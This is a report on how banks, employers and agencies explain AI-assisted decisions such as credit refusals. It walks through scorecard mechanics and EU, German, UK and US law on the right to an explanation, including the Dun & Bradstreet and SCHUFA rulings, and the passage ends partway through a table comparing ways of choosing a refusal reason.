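# Explaining AI decisions to regulators, courts and the people they affect

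## What it means for an organisation to explain an AI decision

Banks, employers and public agencies use AI systems to decide, or to help their staff decide, whom to lend to, whom to interview and which benefit claims to pay. Someone who is refused may want to know why, and the law often entitles them to some kind of answer. Regulators and courts also ask for explanations. Organisational explainability is an organisation's ability to account for a decision to outsiders, with evidence they can check. The AI model supplies only part of what such an account needs.

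### From application to refusal letter

An applicant fills in a form on a bank's website. The bank asks a credit reference agency for a report, which typically contains a credit score and records of past payments, addresses and electoral-roll registration. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (2022) describes this scenario, which was developed with a credit rating agency, and reports that the answer often comes within seconds and without human intervention. The bank uses the form and the report to produce features, the individual pieces of input data that a model uses, such as income or number of late payments.

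A scoring model turns those features into a number that ranks applicants by risk. The plainest kind is a scorecard. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many US banks, describes how modellers build one in a chapter of its examiners' manual written in 2007, the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024). They take a sample of past accounts, normally at least 1,000 good ones, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. "Bad" is a choice that each bank makes; for mainstream customers it usually includes payments 90 days or more overdue. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have behaved, so the modellers have to infer it. They then look for the characteristics that best separate good accounts from bad and award points to each possible answer. Scoring a new applicant is a matter of looking up the points and adding them. With invented figures, the result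 might look like this:

| Feature | Applicant's entry | Points given | Points possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with current employer | 8 months | 15 | 50 |
| Time at present address | 6 years | 40 | 45 |
| Late payments in past two years | One | 45 | 90 |
| Share of available credit in use | 83% | 20 | 85 |
| Recent applications for credit | None | 50 | 50 |
| **Total** | | **170** | **320** |

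The bank requires 200 points, so its system refuses the card.

Managers, not the scorecard, set the cut-off of 200. They weigh the revenue from extra approvals against the extra losses, and the FDIC notes that a bank can grow its portfolio by lowering the cut-off. If the bank had wanted to grow that year and had set the cut-off at 165, it would have approved the same application with the same score.

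Banks also use other rules alongside the score. The underwriting chapter of the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024) gives the example of a bankruptcy on the applicant's file, which a bank may count separately from the score. Some banks send borderline cases to staff, who can override the system's recommendation in either direction. The FDIC calls it a high-side override when staff refuse someone whose score was high enough. Even a flawless account of the score would not explain that refusal, because the score supported approval.

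Finally, suppose the bank's letter says the main reason is that the applicant is using too much of their available credit. This matches the scorecard, where that feature lost 65 points, more than any other. But the 83% may be the result of missing data. According to the FDIC, some lenders don't report a customer's credit limit, and a scoring model may then use the highest balance the customer has ever drawn instead. Say the applicant owes $1,000 on another lender's card and has never owed more than $1,200 on it. The card's limit is $5,000, but the lender never reported it, so the model uses 83% when the true share is 20%. If 20% earns 70 points, the correct total is 220 and the applicant should have been accepted. The letter describes the model accurately, but an applicant who acts on it will pay down the debt instead of getting the missing limit added to their credit file.

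Hiring and benefits decisions work similarly. An employer's software may rank CVs, but a manager decides how many people to interview, and a separate rule may drop anyone without a work permit. A benefits agency may score claims for risk and set its threshold based on how many investigators it has.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020) with The Alan Turing Institute, the country's national institute for data science and AI. The guidance distinguishes a model's *output*, which is a prediction, recommendation or classification, from the *decision*, which is the action that someone or something takes as a result. Sometimes the output leads directly to the decision. A solely automated decision is one that an organisation takes without meaningful human involvement, and it is the main trigger for the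 European rights to an explanation. In other cases, a person considers the output together with other information and then decides.

Responsibility may also be spread across several firms. The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system to make or support decisions, here the bank. The provider develops and supplies the system. A bank that builds its own scorecard is both, but many banks buy one. The FDIC reports that vendors are sometimes unwilling to share key formulas, assumptions or code, and typically offer validation reports by independent parties instead. So the affected person, meaning the person the decision is about, asks for an explanation from a deployer that may not have all the information needed to give one.

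### Four meanings of "explanation"

The bank could explain the refusal by giving the causes of the model's output. This is easy with a scorecard, because the table of points is the model. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes logistic regression, a similarly simple model that weights each feature and adds up the results, as still dominant in predicting default. The causes are harder to give for a large neural network, which passes the inputs through many layers of calculation and contains no single number that corresponds to "points lost for late payments".

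For such models, organisations use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the output, without simplifying the model itself. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) illustrates the main kinds with a refused loan. Feature attribution gives each feature a share of the output (the applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% towards the rejection). LIME, a popular attribution method, calculates these shares by building a simpler model that approximates the one being explained. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output (an applicant of 50 or younger would have got the loan). Explanations can be local, about one case, or global, about the model's general behaviour. The two can differ, as when income carries half the weight across all applicants but credit history decides a particular case. Post-hoc explanations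 can also be wrong, because the methods do not guarantee faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the output.

Knowing what caused a decision doesn't tell us whether the bank was entitled to act on those causes. An applicant who asks, "Why should that count against me?" is asking for a justification. The bank could say that borrowers who use most of their credit default more often, that the law permits it to use this information, and that it applies the same cut-off to everyone. Górski thinks consumers are owed this kind of justification and that technical explanations mostly fail to provide it. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, the reasons that support it. We expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant provisions and an argument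 connecting them, not a record of firing neurons. A judge who relies on an expert must also do more than report what the expert decided. On this view, a bank that relies on a score should justify its decision in the same way.

The comparison with judges is a good one, but it also shows a weakness of justifications. As Górski himself says, the bias or intuition that moves a judge may differ from the reasons in the judgment. A bank could likewise write a respectable justification for a refusal that had some other cause, without the applicant knowing. A justification is worth having only if it gives the reasons the bank actually acted on, and establishing that takes evidence of what caused the decision.

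A request to explain a system can also be a request to disclose its design, including the categories of data, the model's purpose, its weights and perhaps its source code. Companies resist disclosing the last two as trade secrets. Górski thinks consumers would gain little from them anyway, because a refused applicant can't learn what to do next from a page of weights. That seems right for the applicant, but much less so for an expert the applicant hires. Disclosure could also help people game the system. The ICO and the Turing Institute accept that an organisation looking for fraud may need to withhold more of its reasoning, but they want it to start from openness and document its reasons for any limit.

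Finally, the bank could offer evidence that the system works. Modellers usually hold back part of their sample, score it with the finished model and check that the accounts with worse scores defaulted more often. After launch, the bank compares its forecasts with what borrowers did. These checks give strong evidence about borrowers as a group but weak evidence about any one applicant. If one in ten applicants just below the cut-off would default, the model would still pass its tests, even though nine in ten of the applicants the bank refused in that band would have repaid.

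Mechanistic interpretability bears on the first of these questions, the causes of an output. It tries to identify the internal computations by which a model produces its outputs, for instance by tracing circuits inside a neural network. Organisational explainability is broader, because an organisation has to account for the whole decision, including the data, the cut-off, the rules and whatever staff did. The two also serve different audiences. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) matches explanation methods to the people best placed to use them. It lists only developers for circuit tracing, and recommends counterfactuals for decision-makers, auditors and the people affected. If the bank's model were a neural network, a complete map of it would be a scientific achievement, but it would end at the score of 170 and would not reveal the unreported credit limit.

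### What each audience needs

An affected person can use an explanation to correct a mistake, to adapt or to contest the decision, and each use requires different information. To correct a mistake, the applicant needs to see what data the bank used and where it came from; "83%, from the agency's report" would have been enough to expose the missing limit. To adapt, they need to know of a change they can make. Górski contrasts cancelling some credit cards with becoming younger, which is impossible. To contest the decision, they need the reasons for it and the name of a team that can review the case and overturn the decision. Contestability is the person's ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it changed, so even a well-written letter does not provide it without a route to a reviewer.

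A regulator needs to check compliance across many cases, so it needs statistics and can do little with one letter. FDIC examiners test whether a bank's own validation of its models is sound, rather than validating the models themselves. As a simple check, they can compare the rate of late payment at each score interval, which should rise as the scores get riskier. They also look at overrides, using measures such as the high-side override rate, which is the number of applicants above the cut-off whom the bank refused, divided by all applicants above the cut-off. Exceptions to policy that look harmless individually may be a concern in total. The FDIC also considers an absence of exceptions suspicious, because the policy may be too vague for anything to breach it. A regulator concerned with discrimination would sort the same decisions by sex or ethnicity, a comparison that no individual applicant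 could make.

Courts usually deal with disputes about particular decisions. In such a dispute, the bank's explanation is one party's claim, and the other side must be able to test it. That requires a decision record, meaning the stored data, model version, rules and human actions from which an expert can reconstruct one decision. With the agency's report as it stood on the day of the decision, the applicant's expert could enter the correct limit, run the scorecard again and find that the total rises from 170 to 220. Without that report, the court would have only the bank's letter and the applicant's denial. The law firm Clifford Chance's *Moving forward on explainable AI* (2020) predicted that courts would look closely at both the explanation and the governance behind it, since the parties would probably have to disclose documents about each.

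### Process-based and outcome-based explanations

The ICO and the Turing Institute distinguish two types of explanation, which cut across the four meanings above. A *process-based* explanation shows that the organisation followed good practice in designing and using the system. An *outcome-based* explanation clarifies the result of a specific decision in everyday language. If a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, it also covers how and why they reached their judgement. For the credit card, the process-based explanation would include how the bank chose its sample, who tested the scorecard and how the bank watches for bias. The outcome-based explanation would include the applicant's entries, the points they lost and how the bank applied a statistical result to this individual.

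The guidance applies the division between process and outcome to six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. The division fits some types better than others. Responsibility, meaning who is answerable for what, is strictly speaking all process, and the guidance uses the outcome part to explain how to request a human review. On accuracy, it acknowledges that an organisation may be unable to guarantee a correct result for any one person, and suggests reporting test results and their uncertainty.

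An organisation needs to explain both its process and the individual decision, because neither explanation can replace the other. The bank in the example could have followed every recommended procedure and still refused the applicant because of a gap in another lender's reporting. It could also explain each refusal clearly while its scorecard treated one group of applicants worse than another. Organisations are tempted to rely on the process explanation because they can write it once and send it to everybody.

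The ICO presents the 2020 guidance as good practice, not a statutory code, and its online *Definitions* page carries a notice that the text is under review following the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The ICO's newer draft guidance on automated decisions, open for consultation until 29 May 2026, puts more emphasis on explaining outcomes. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, an organisation would have to tell people which aspects of their case influenced the result, and repeating the privacy notice would not be enough.

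## What people can demand under European law

An applicant turned down by a bank in the European Union may be able to demand an explanation under several laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to almost every organisation that handles personal data, and most of the case law concerns it. Newer laws add rights for borrowers, people with a credit score and people affected by high-risk AI systems. Each law applies under different conditions, so an applicant with a good claim under one may have none under another.

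### Articles 22 and 15 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a "right not to be subject to" decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU Court of Justice reads this as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects. An organisation may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can insist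 that a human intervene, give their own point of view and contest the decision.

Under the right of access in Article 15, anyone can ask an organisation whether it holds personal data about them and get a copy, even if no automated decision was made. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to know about automated decisions of the kind in Article 22 and, "at least in those cases", to receive meaningful information about the logic involved, the significance of the processing and its likely consequences. The words "at least" could support a wider right, but courts have tended to apply the duty to explain only when Article 22 applies. In an Austrian case on the legal database gesetzefinden.at (2026), a mail-order company had looked up a customer's credit rating, which it could use to decide whether to allow payment by instalments or on invoice. The lower court made the duty to explain depend on whether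 Article 22 applied.

An organisation normally has a month to answer a request and must use clear and plain language. Articles 13 and 14 require it to provide the same kind of information about automated decisions without waiting for a request.

No employee looked at the refused credit card application from the previous section, so Article 22 applies. The applicant can ask how the bank arrived at the refusal, then demand that a person review the case and tell that person about the other card's unreported limit. If an employee had properly weighed the application before refusing it, the applicant would probably have lost the right to an explanation of the logic. They would still have had the right to a copy of their data, which is more useful in this case because Article 16 entitles people to have inaccurate data corrected.

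### The dispute of 2017

For years it was unclear whether the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" meant an explanation of a particular decision. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2017) that the GDPR would in effect allow people to ask for one. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed the same year in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*.

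Wachter and colleagues concluded from the GDPR's text and drafting history that people could learn how a system worked in general, but not why it had refused them. A right to an explanation of a decision appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, and recitals guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves. Article 22(3) lists the rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision, but not a right to an explanation. The European Parliament had wanted that right in the binding text, and the final version left it out, which made the omission look deliberate. Article 15(1)(h) uses the same words as Articles 13 and 14, which require organisations to inform people when they collect the data, before there is any decision to explain.

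Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if the person can do something with it. At a minimum, it should help them use their other rights under the GDPR, such as the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that one can separate how a system works in general from how it reached a particular result. They are plainly right about scorecards, because an applicant who has the table of points and their own entries can calculate their score. The point also holds in principle for a large neural network, but it doesn't help the applicant, who couldn't do the calculation.

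Both sides had read the articles correctly, but they disagreed about whether to interpret an ambiguous phrase by the drafting history or by the purpose of the right. Only the Court of Justice could resolve that disagreement.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The case that settled it began when an Austrian woman, called CK in the court papers, tried to take out or extend a mobile phone contract at €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found her not creditworthy enough.

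CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic. D&B challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from disclosing more. It had told CK only her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the court held that this was too little for her to understand how D&B had calculated the score, and that D&B had not properly justified withholding the rest.

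That decision became final, but D&B gave CK nothing further. The City Council of Vienna refused her request to enforce it, on the ground that D&B had already done enough. She then sued in the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to help it work out exactly what D&B should hand over.

The expert thought D&B should disclose at least the personal data it had processed (date of birth, address, sex and so on), the mathematical formula behind the score, the value it had assigned to CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this, D&B should also supply a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

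D&B had shown CK a score that suggested very good credit, but the phone operator received an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that D&B's information did not match the facts. It asked the Court of Justice what a company has to disclose, whether the person must be able to verify it, and what happens when the company claims a trade secret.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice started from the purpose of the right. People who don't understand the reasons for an automated decision can't effectively contest it, so Article 15(1)(h) has to give them "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced in their case. This is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued. Wachter and colleagues had found only a right to general information in Article 15. The judges used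 Recital 71 to help interpret the article, so the recital's lack of binding force no longer mattered.

CK was entitled to learn the procedure and principles that D&B had actually applied to her data, in a form that let her understand which of her data it had used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. For profiling like D&B's, the judges suggested that the Vienna court might decide it was sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the judges did not call it that. They did not consider whether the methods for producing counterfactuals are reliable.

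They also dealt with the two conflicting scores. If D&B had never sent CK the profile it gave the phone operator, she could get it through her ordinary right of access, since a score a company generates about someone is also personal data. D&B also had to explain why that profile differed from the result it reached by "equal weighting".

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person affected may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access that would compromise a business secret. The Court of Justice ruled this out because a national law can't fix in advance the outcome of a case-by-case assessment.

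The ruling is weakest on verification. The Vienna court had warned that, without verification, a company could give false information and get away with it. The words "actually applied" make a false explanation unlawful, but they don't help the person discover that it is false. The list of other people's scores would have let CK check the explanation, at least with an expert's help, but she has no automatic right to it. She depends on an authority or a court being willing to check. She won her case in October 2019, but by February 2025 she still had not learned why she was refused a €10 contract.

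### When a score is itself the decision

The phone operator had refused CK, so D&B could have argued that it had decided nothing itself. The Court of Justice had already ruled out that argument on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score and could not understand its answer. According to the German chamber of commerce IHK Saarland, the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act because he considered SCHUFA's answers sufficient. The Administrative Court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice whether there had been an automated decision.

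SCHUFA argued that it supplied a probability and the bank decided. The bank couldn't explain a score it had not calculated. If both were right, nobody would owe the applicant an explanation. According to the law firm Heuking's (2026) summary, the judges held that producing the probability can itself be the automated decision if it is decisive for what a third party does. Their test was whether the third party "draws strongly" on the score. The duty to explain then falls on the agency, which knows the model. The prohibition in Article 22 also applies to the agency, so it needs one of the three exceptions to produce such scores.

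A phone operator that turns away everyone below a certain agency score clearly draws strongly on that score. The bank in the credit-card example takes only raw entries from the agency and applies its own scorecard, so the bank makes the decision. Many lenders do something in between, and their applicants can't see what it is, so they can't easily tell whether the test is met.

### The German judgments of October 2026

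On 21 October 2026 Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, ruled on four claims brought against SCHUFA (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25). SCHUFA won all four appeals. Drawing on the written judgments, Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the court set aside the Dresden Higher Regional Court's rulings where they had gone against SCHUFA, and sent the cases back for a new hearing and decision. The reasoning, almost identical in all four judgments, is much less favourable to SCHUFA than the result.

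Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, describes the leading case. In October 2023 a man received a letter from SCHUFA with a table of his scores that it had sent to its customers over the previous twelve months. Each score was accompanied by ratings between "++" and "--" for types of data such as past payment problems and the length of his credit history. The letter also gave him a "base score" of 20.22%. The estimated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% across inquiries from the same bank, and the letter did not explain why. The Dresden court ordered SCHUFA to disclose how it weighted the criteria that most influenced the score and to explain the score's *Aussagekraft*, roughly its informative value.

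The federal judges agreed with the Dresden court that calculating a score is already a solely automated decision, even before SCHUFA sends the score to anyone. But they disagreed with its view that the effect on the claimant was irrelevant. They held that a score significantly affects someone only if a third party relies decisively on it when entering into, performing or ending a contract.

SCHUFA says it calculates the base score only for the person's own information and never passes it on. If that is true, no third party can have relied on the score, and the GDPR gives no right to an explanation of how SCHUFA calculated it. The federal court did not decide whether SCHUFA's claim is true, so the court in Dresden must.

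The judgments make the claim much easier to prove for people who have been refused something. The burden of proof remains with claimants, who rarely know what happened inside the bank, but they now only have to show that the agency sent a score to a company and that an adverse decision about a contract followed close in time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive unless the agency casts doubt on that. Six higher regional courts had required more, and the federal judges expressly disagreed with them. Banks' legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves did not help SCHUFA, because that duty does not show how much weight a bank gives the score in practice.

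If the presumption stands, the 2023 letter was inadequate. SCHUFA would have to explain the criteria it uses to rate each type of data and how it weighs the types against each other. It would also have to address obvious puzzles, such as widely differing scores. It would not have to hand over a formula, and it could still claim that a particular detail is a trade secret. A court or regulator would then weigh the interests, as in CK's case. The judges rejected only the general objection, on which SCHUFA's case depended, that explanations of this kind reveal a secret.

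The claimants lost on one point of substance, their demand for an explanation of the score's informative value, because the court held that the GDPR gives no right to information about a scoring model's scientific soundness. The court also found two phrases in the Dresden order too vague: "informative value" and the criteria with the "most" influence. The claimants may reword their requests.

The lawyer Beata Hubrig (2026) welcomes the presumption in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary for the German news site netzpolitik.org. She calls it the lightning-and-thunder rule, because the court infers that a refusal that follows a SCHUFA score was caused by it. She objects to the rest of the ruling because people who only want to know how SCHUFA rates them must wait until they have lost a loan or a flat. In her view, this reduces the right of access to a tool for limiting damage afterwards.

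The court can fairly answer that Article 22 requires a significant effect, and that the Court of Justice justified the right to an explanation by the need to contest a decision. But the right of access also exists so that people can check whether an organisation is using their data lawfully, and they shouldn't have to be refused before they can do that. In Germany, Hubrig's objection has also been somewhat weaker since 20 November 2026, when a new rule on scoring took effect.

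### Section 37a of the German data protection act

The German parliament passed Section 37a on 17 April 2026 as an addition to a wider law on consumer credit, according to the law firm Noerr's *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed* (2026). The section uses the GDPR's exception for automated decisions that national law authorises. Subject to conditions, it permits scores that predict a person's behaviour for the purpose of a contract, and credit agencies' scores of people's ability and willingness to pay.

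The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), the committee report with the text and the official reasons, lists data that nobody may use to create such a score, including age, sex, name, address, social-network data and payments into and out of bank accounts. This is a real change, because Rijo notes that the data types described in the SCHUFA judgments include date of birth, gender, the number of addresses a person has used and, in some circumstances, address data. Credit agencies may also count only certain unpaid debts. A debt qualifies, for example, if the creditor sent at least two written reminders, the first at least four weeks earlier, and warned the debtor about the credit agency, and the debtor did not dispute the debt.

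On request, whoever creates a score must disclose:

- the personal data and criteria it used
- the weighting of the categories and individual criteria with the most influence
- the informative value of the particular score
- the scores it has created and who received them

These duties and the bans on certain data support each other. An applicant who learns that a disputed debt lowered their score can point to a possible breach of the law without understanding the model.

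The section gives people more than the federal court was willing to find in the GDPR, because its wording does not make the duty to disclose depend on a refusal and it expressly covers informative value. The committee suggests expressing that value with a Gini coefficient, which measures how well a model separates people who default from people who pay, and a comparison of the person's score with those of other parts of the population. The comparison will probably mean more to most people, since a Gini coefficient, like a bank's own validation tests, is evidence about borrowers as a group.

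The section uses almost exactly the phrases that the federal court found too vague for a court order, so claimants will have to specify what they want. A base score looks like a score of someone's ability and willingness to pay, but SCHUFA could argue that the section, as an exception to Article 22, applies only where Article 22 does. No court has ruled on this argument yet.

People can also contest a decision based on a score, give their point of view and have a human decide. In its cost estimate, the committee expects 20,000 such cases a year, at 15 minutes each. It assumes eight million requests for information a year, 5% of them about people without a wholly positive file, and that 5% of those people will contest the result. Fifteen minutes is enough to correct a wrong entry, but hardly enough to reconsider a judgement about someone's finances. The data required for the disclosure need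 only be kept for one year, so it may be gone if people ask later.

### The Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act

The new Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225) works through national laws, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, according to the Austrian parliament's summary. Article 18(8) covers any assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data, even if the decision is not based solely on that processing. If a bank employee had considered the score alongside other papers before refusing the card, the GDPR right would probably have fallen away, but the applicant could still ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their own view and ask for a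 review of both the assessment and the decision.

The lender has the duty to explain, but it may not know enough to explain a score it gets from an agency. The Court of Justice faced this problem in 2023. In Germany, the applicant can ask the agency for the missing part of the explanation under section 37a. Elsewhere, the applicant would have to rely on the GDPR and show that the score was decisive.

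Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers more than credit decisions. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes systems for hiring, public benefits and credit scoring (but not for detecting financial fraud). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give them a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it will probably add little for borrowers. It could matter much more to a job applicant rejected by a manager after software ranked the CVs.

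| | Trigger | What the person can get | Who owes it | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPR, Article 15(1)(h)** | Solely automated decision with significant effects | Procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and an explanation of the result | Whoever took the decision, including an agency whose score was decisive | 25 May 2018 |
| **Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8)** | Credit assessment that involves automated processing | Explanation of the assessment, its logic and risks; a review | Lender | 20 November 2026 |
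| **German data protection act, section 37a** | Creation of a score for a contract, or of an agency's payment score | Data, criteria, main weights, informative value, scores and recipients | Whoever creates the score | 20 November 2026 |
| **AI Act, Article 86** | Decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with significant adverse effects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Deployer | 2 August 2026 on paper; probably 2 December 2027 in practice |

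Article 86 has a double date because of an amendment, Regulation 2026/1744. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so it applies from the general start date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the European Commission's proposal for the amendment postponed the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, along with the duties of their providers and deployers. A claimant could argue that Annex III already lists the systems and that this is enough. Anyone who relies on Article 86 before December 2027 can expect the deployer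 to reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rule applies, which seems the stronger argument.

In November 2025, the Commission also proposed, in a separate package, to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. The new version would list the situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that a company can regard an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The June 2026 adoption concerned the AI Act and did not include this change. The proposal still appears to be pending, and section 37a, which took effect in November, refers to the existing Article 22.

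### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. In most circumstances, organisations may now take significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, and strict limits remain mainly for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act does not specify how detailed that information must be. British courts may take account of the judgment in CK's case but do not have to follow it, so for now much depends on the final version of the ICO's guidance.

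## Reasons for refusal in US law and how lenders calculate them

In the United States, a lender that refuses an application must give its reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them, whether a computer or an employee made the decision. Applicants don't have to show that the decision was solely automated, as they often must in Europe. But the duty covers little besides credit, and a lender can meet it with a few words per reason. The lender has to calculate which reasons to give, and the law leaves much of the method up to the lender.

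### Two duties when a lender says no

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending, and since 1976 it has also required lenders to give reasons for "adverse action", which includes refusing an application, closing an account, worsening its terms or refusing to raise a credit limit. The lender then sends a letter called an adverse action notice.

Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. A lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of the qualifying score, as in "you scored 170 and we require 200". The Official Interpretations, a commentary published with the regulation, add that the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If an employee overrode a passing score, the notice must give the employee's reason, not the applicant's weakest feature on the scorecard.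 The lender must name a principal reason even if the applicant won't see how it relates to repaying a loan; the commentary's example is "age of automobile". But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why that factor counted against the applicant.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency in charge of Regulation B. Its circular 2022-03, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), quotes a Senate report and court rulings on why lenders must explain their decisions. Lenders who know they must explain themselves are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can improve their credit or correct a mistake.

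When a lender relies on a report from a credit agency or a similar company, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) separately requires the lender to name that company. According to Credit Plainly's consumer guide *Adverse Action Notice* (2026), the notice should also say that the agency didn't make the decision, and the applicant has 60 days to ask the agency for a free copy of the report. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries.

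These key factors explain the agency's score, not the lender's decision, and under the Official Interpretations, listing them does not satisfy ECOA. A lender might tell someone with a middling score that they have too many recent enquiries, when it refused them because their income was too low for the loan.

The applicant whose other card had an unreported credit limit would need both parts of the letter. The ECOA part would give a reason such as "credit use" but not the mistaken 83%. The FCRA part would lead them to the agency's report, where they could see that the limit was missing if they knew to look for it.

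### The two circulars and what remains of them

In circular 2022-03, the CFPB said that a lender's duty to give specific and accurate reasons is the same for every credit decision, however complex its algorithm. A lender therefore may not use a model that prevents it from giving such reasons, and failing to understand its own model is no defence. In an endnote, the CFPB added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. Read literally, the circular bans some models from lending, though it may not have had that effect in practice.

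Circular 2023-03 dealt with the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms. The Official Interpretations already said that a lender can't tick the closest item if it isn't the real reason. The CFPB applied this to the unusual data that complex models can use. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of how they spent their money, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. If an algorithm led a lender to refuse someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate too.

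The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 and does not appear to have reissued them. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) covered dozens of documents and did not criticise either circular's reading of the law. The agency said it wanted to issue guidance only where this reduced the burden on companies, and it was cutting back its enforcement. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but said it would not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them.

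The withdrawal of the circulars did not change lenders' legal duties. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), which advises consumers' lawyers, pointed out that the statutes, regulations and Official Interpretations are unchanged, and that courts can still adopt a withdrawn document's reasoning if they find it persuasive. NCLC is an advocate, but it seems to be right about circular 2022-03, because most of that circular quotes binding rules. A court could reach the same conclusion as the circular from the requirement to describe the factors actually scored. Circular 2023-03 is easier to dispute, since its examples depend on a judgement about how specific a reason has to be.

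The CFPB has since amended Regulation B. The summary of its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, lists changes on disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, but none on adverse action notices. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) gives the rule's effective date as 21 July 2026 and reports that the rule expressly eliminates the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for using a neutral factor that disproportionately excluded a protected group, even if it had not meant to discriminate.

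This makes notices less useful to people who suspect discrimination. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). An applicant whose notice mentions rental history could once have used Regulation B to challenge that factor's effect on a protected group, but would now have to find another legal basis or show that the lender treated them differently because of a protected characteristic. The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations in Massachusetts sued over the changes on 29 October, Rouzer reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

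### One applicant, two main reasons

Suppose a lender scores four features and requires 180 points. An applicant gets 145, so the lender owes them a reason. With invented figures, it could look for one in two ways:

| Feature | Applicant's points | Maximum | Lost against maximum | Average of all applicants | Lost against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 100 | 40 | 85 | **25** |
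| Credit use | 20 | 90 | **70** | 40 | 20 |
| Account age | 30 | 70 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
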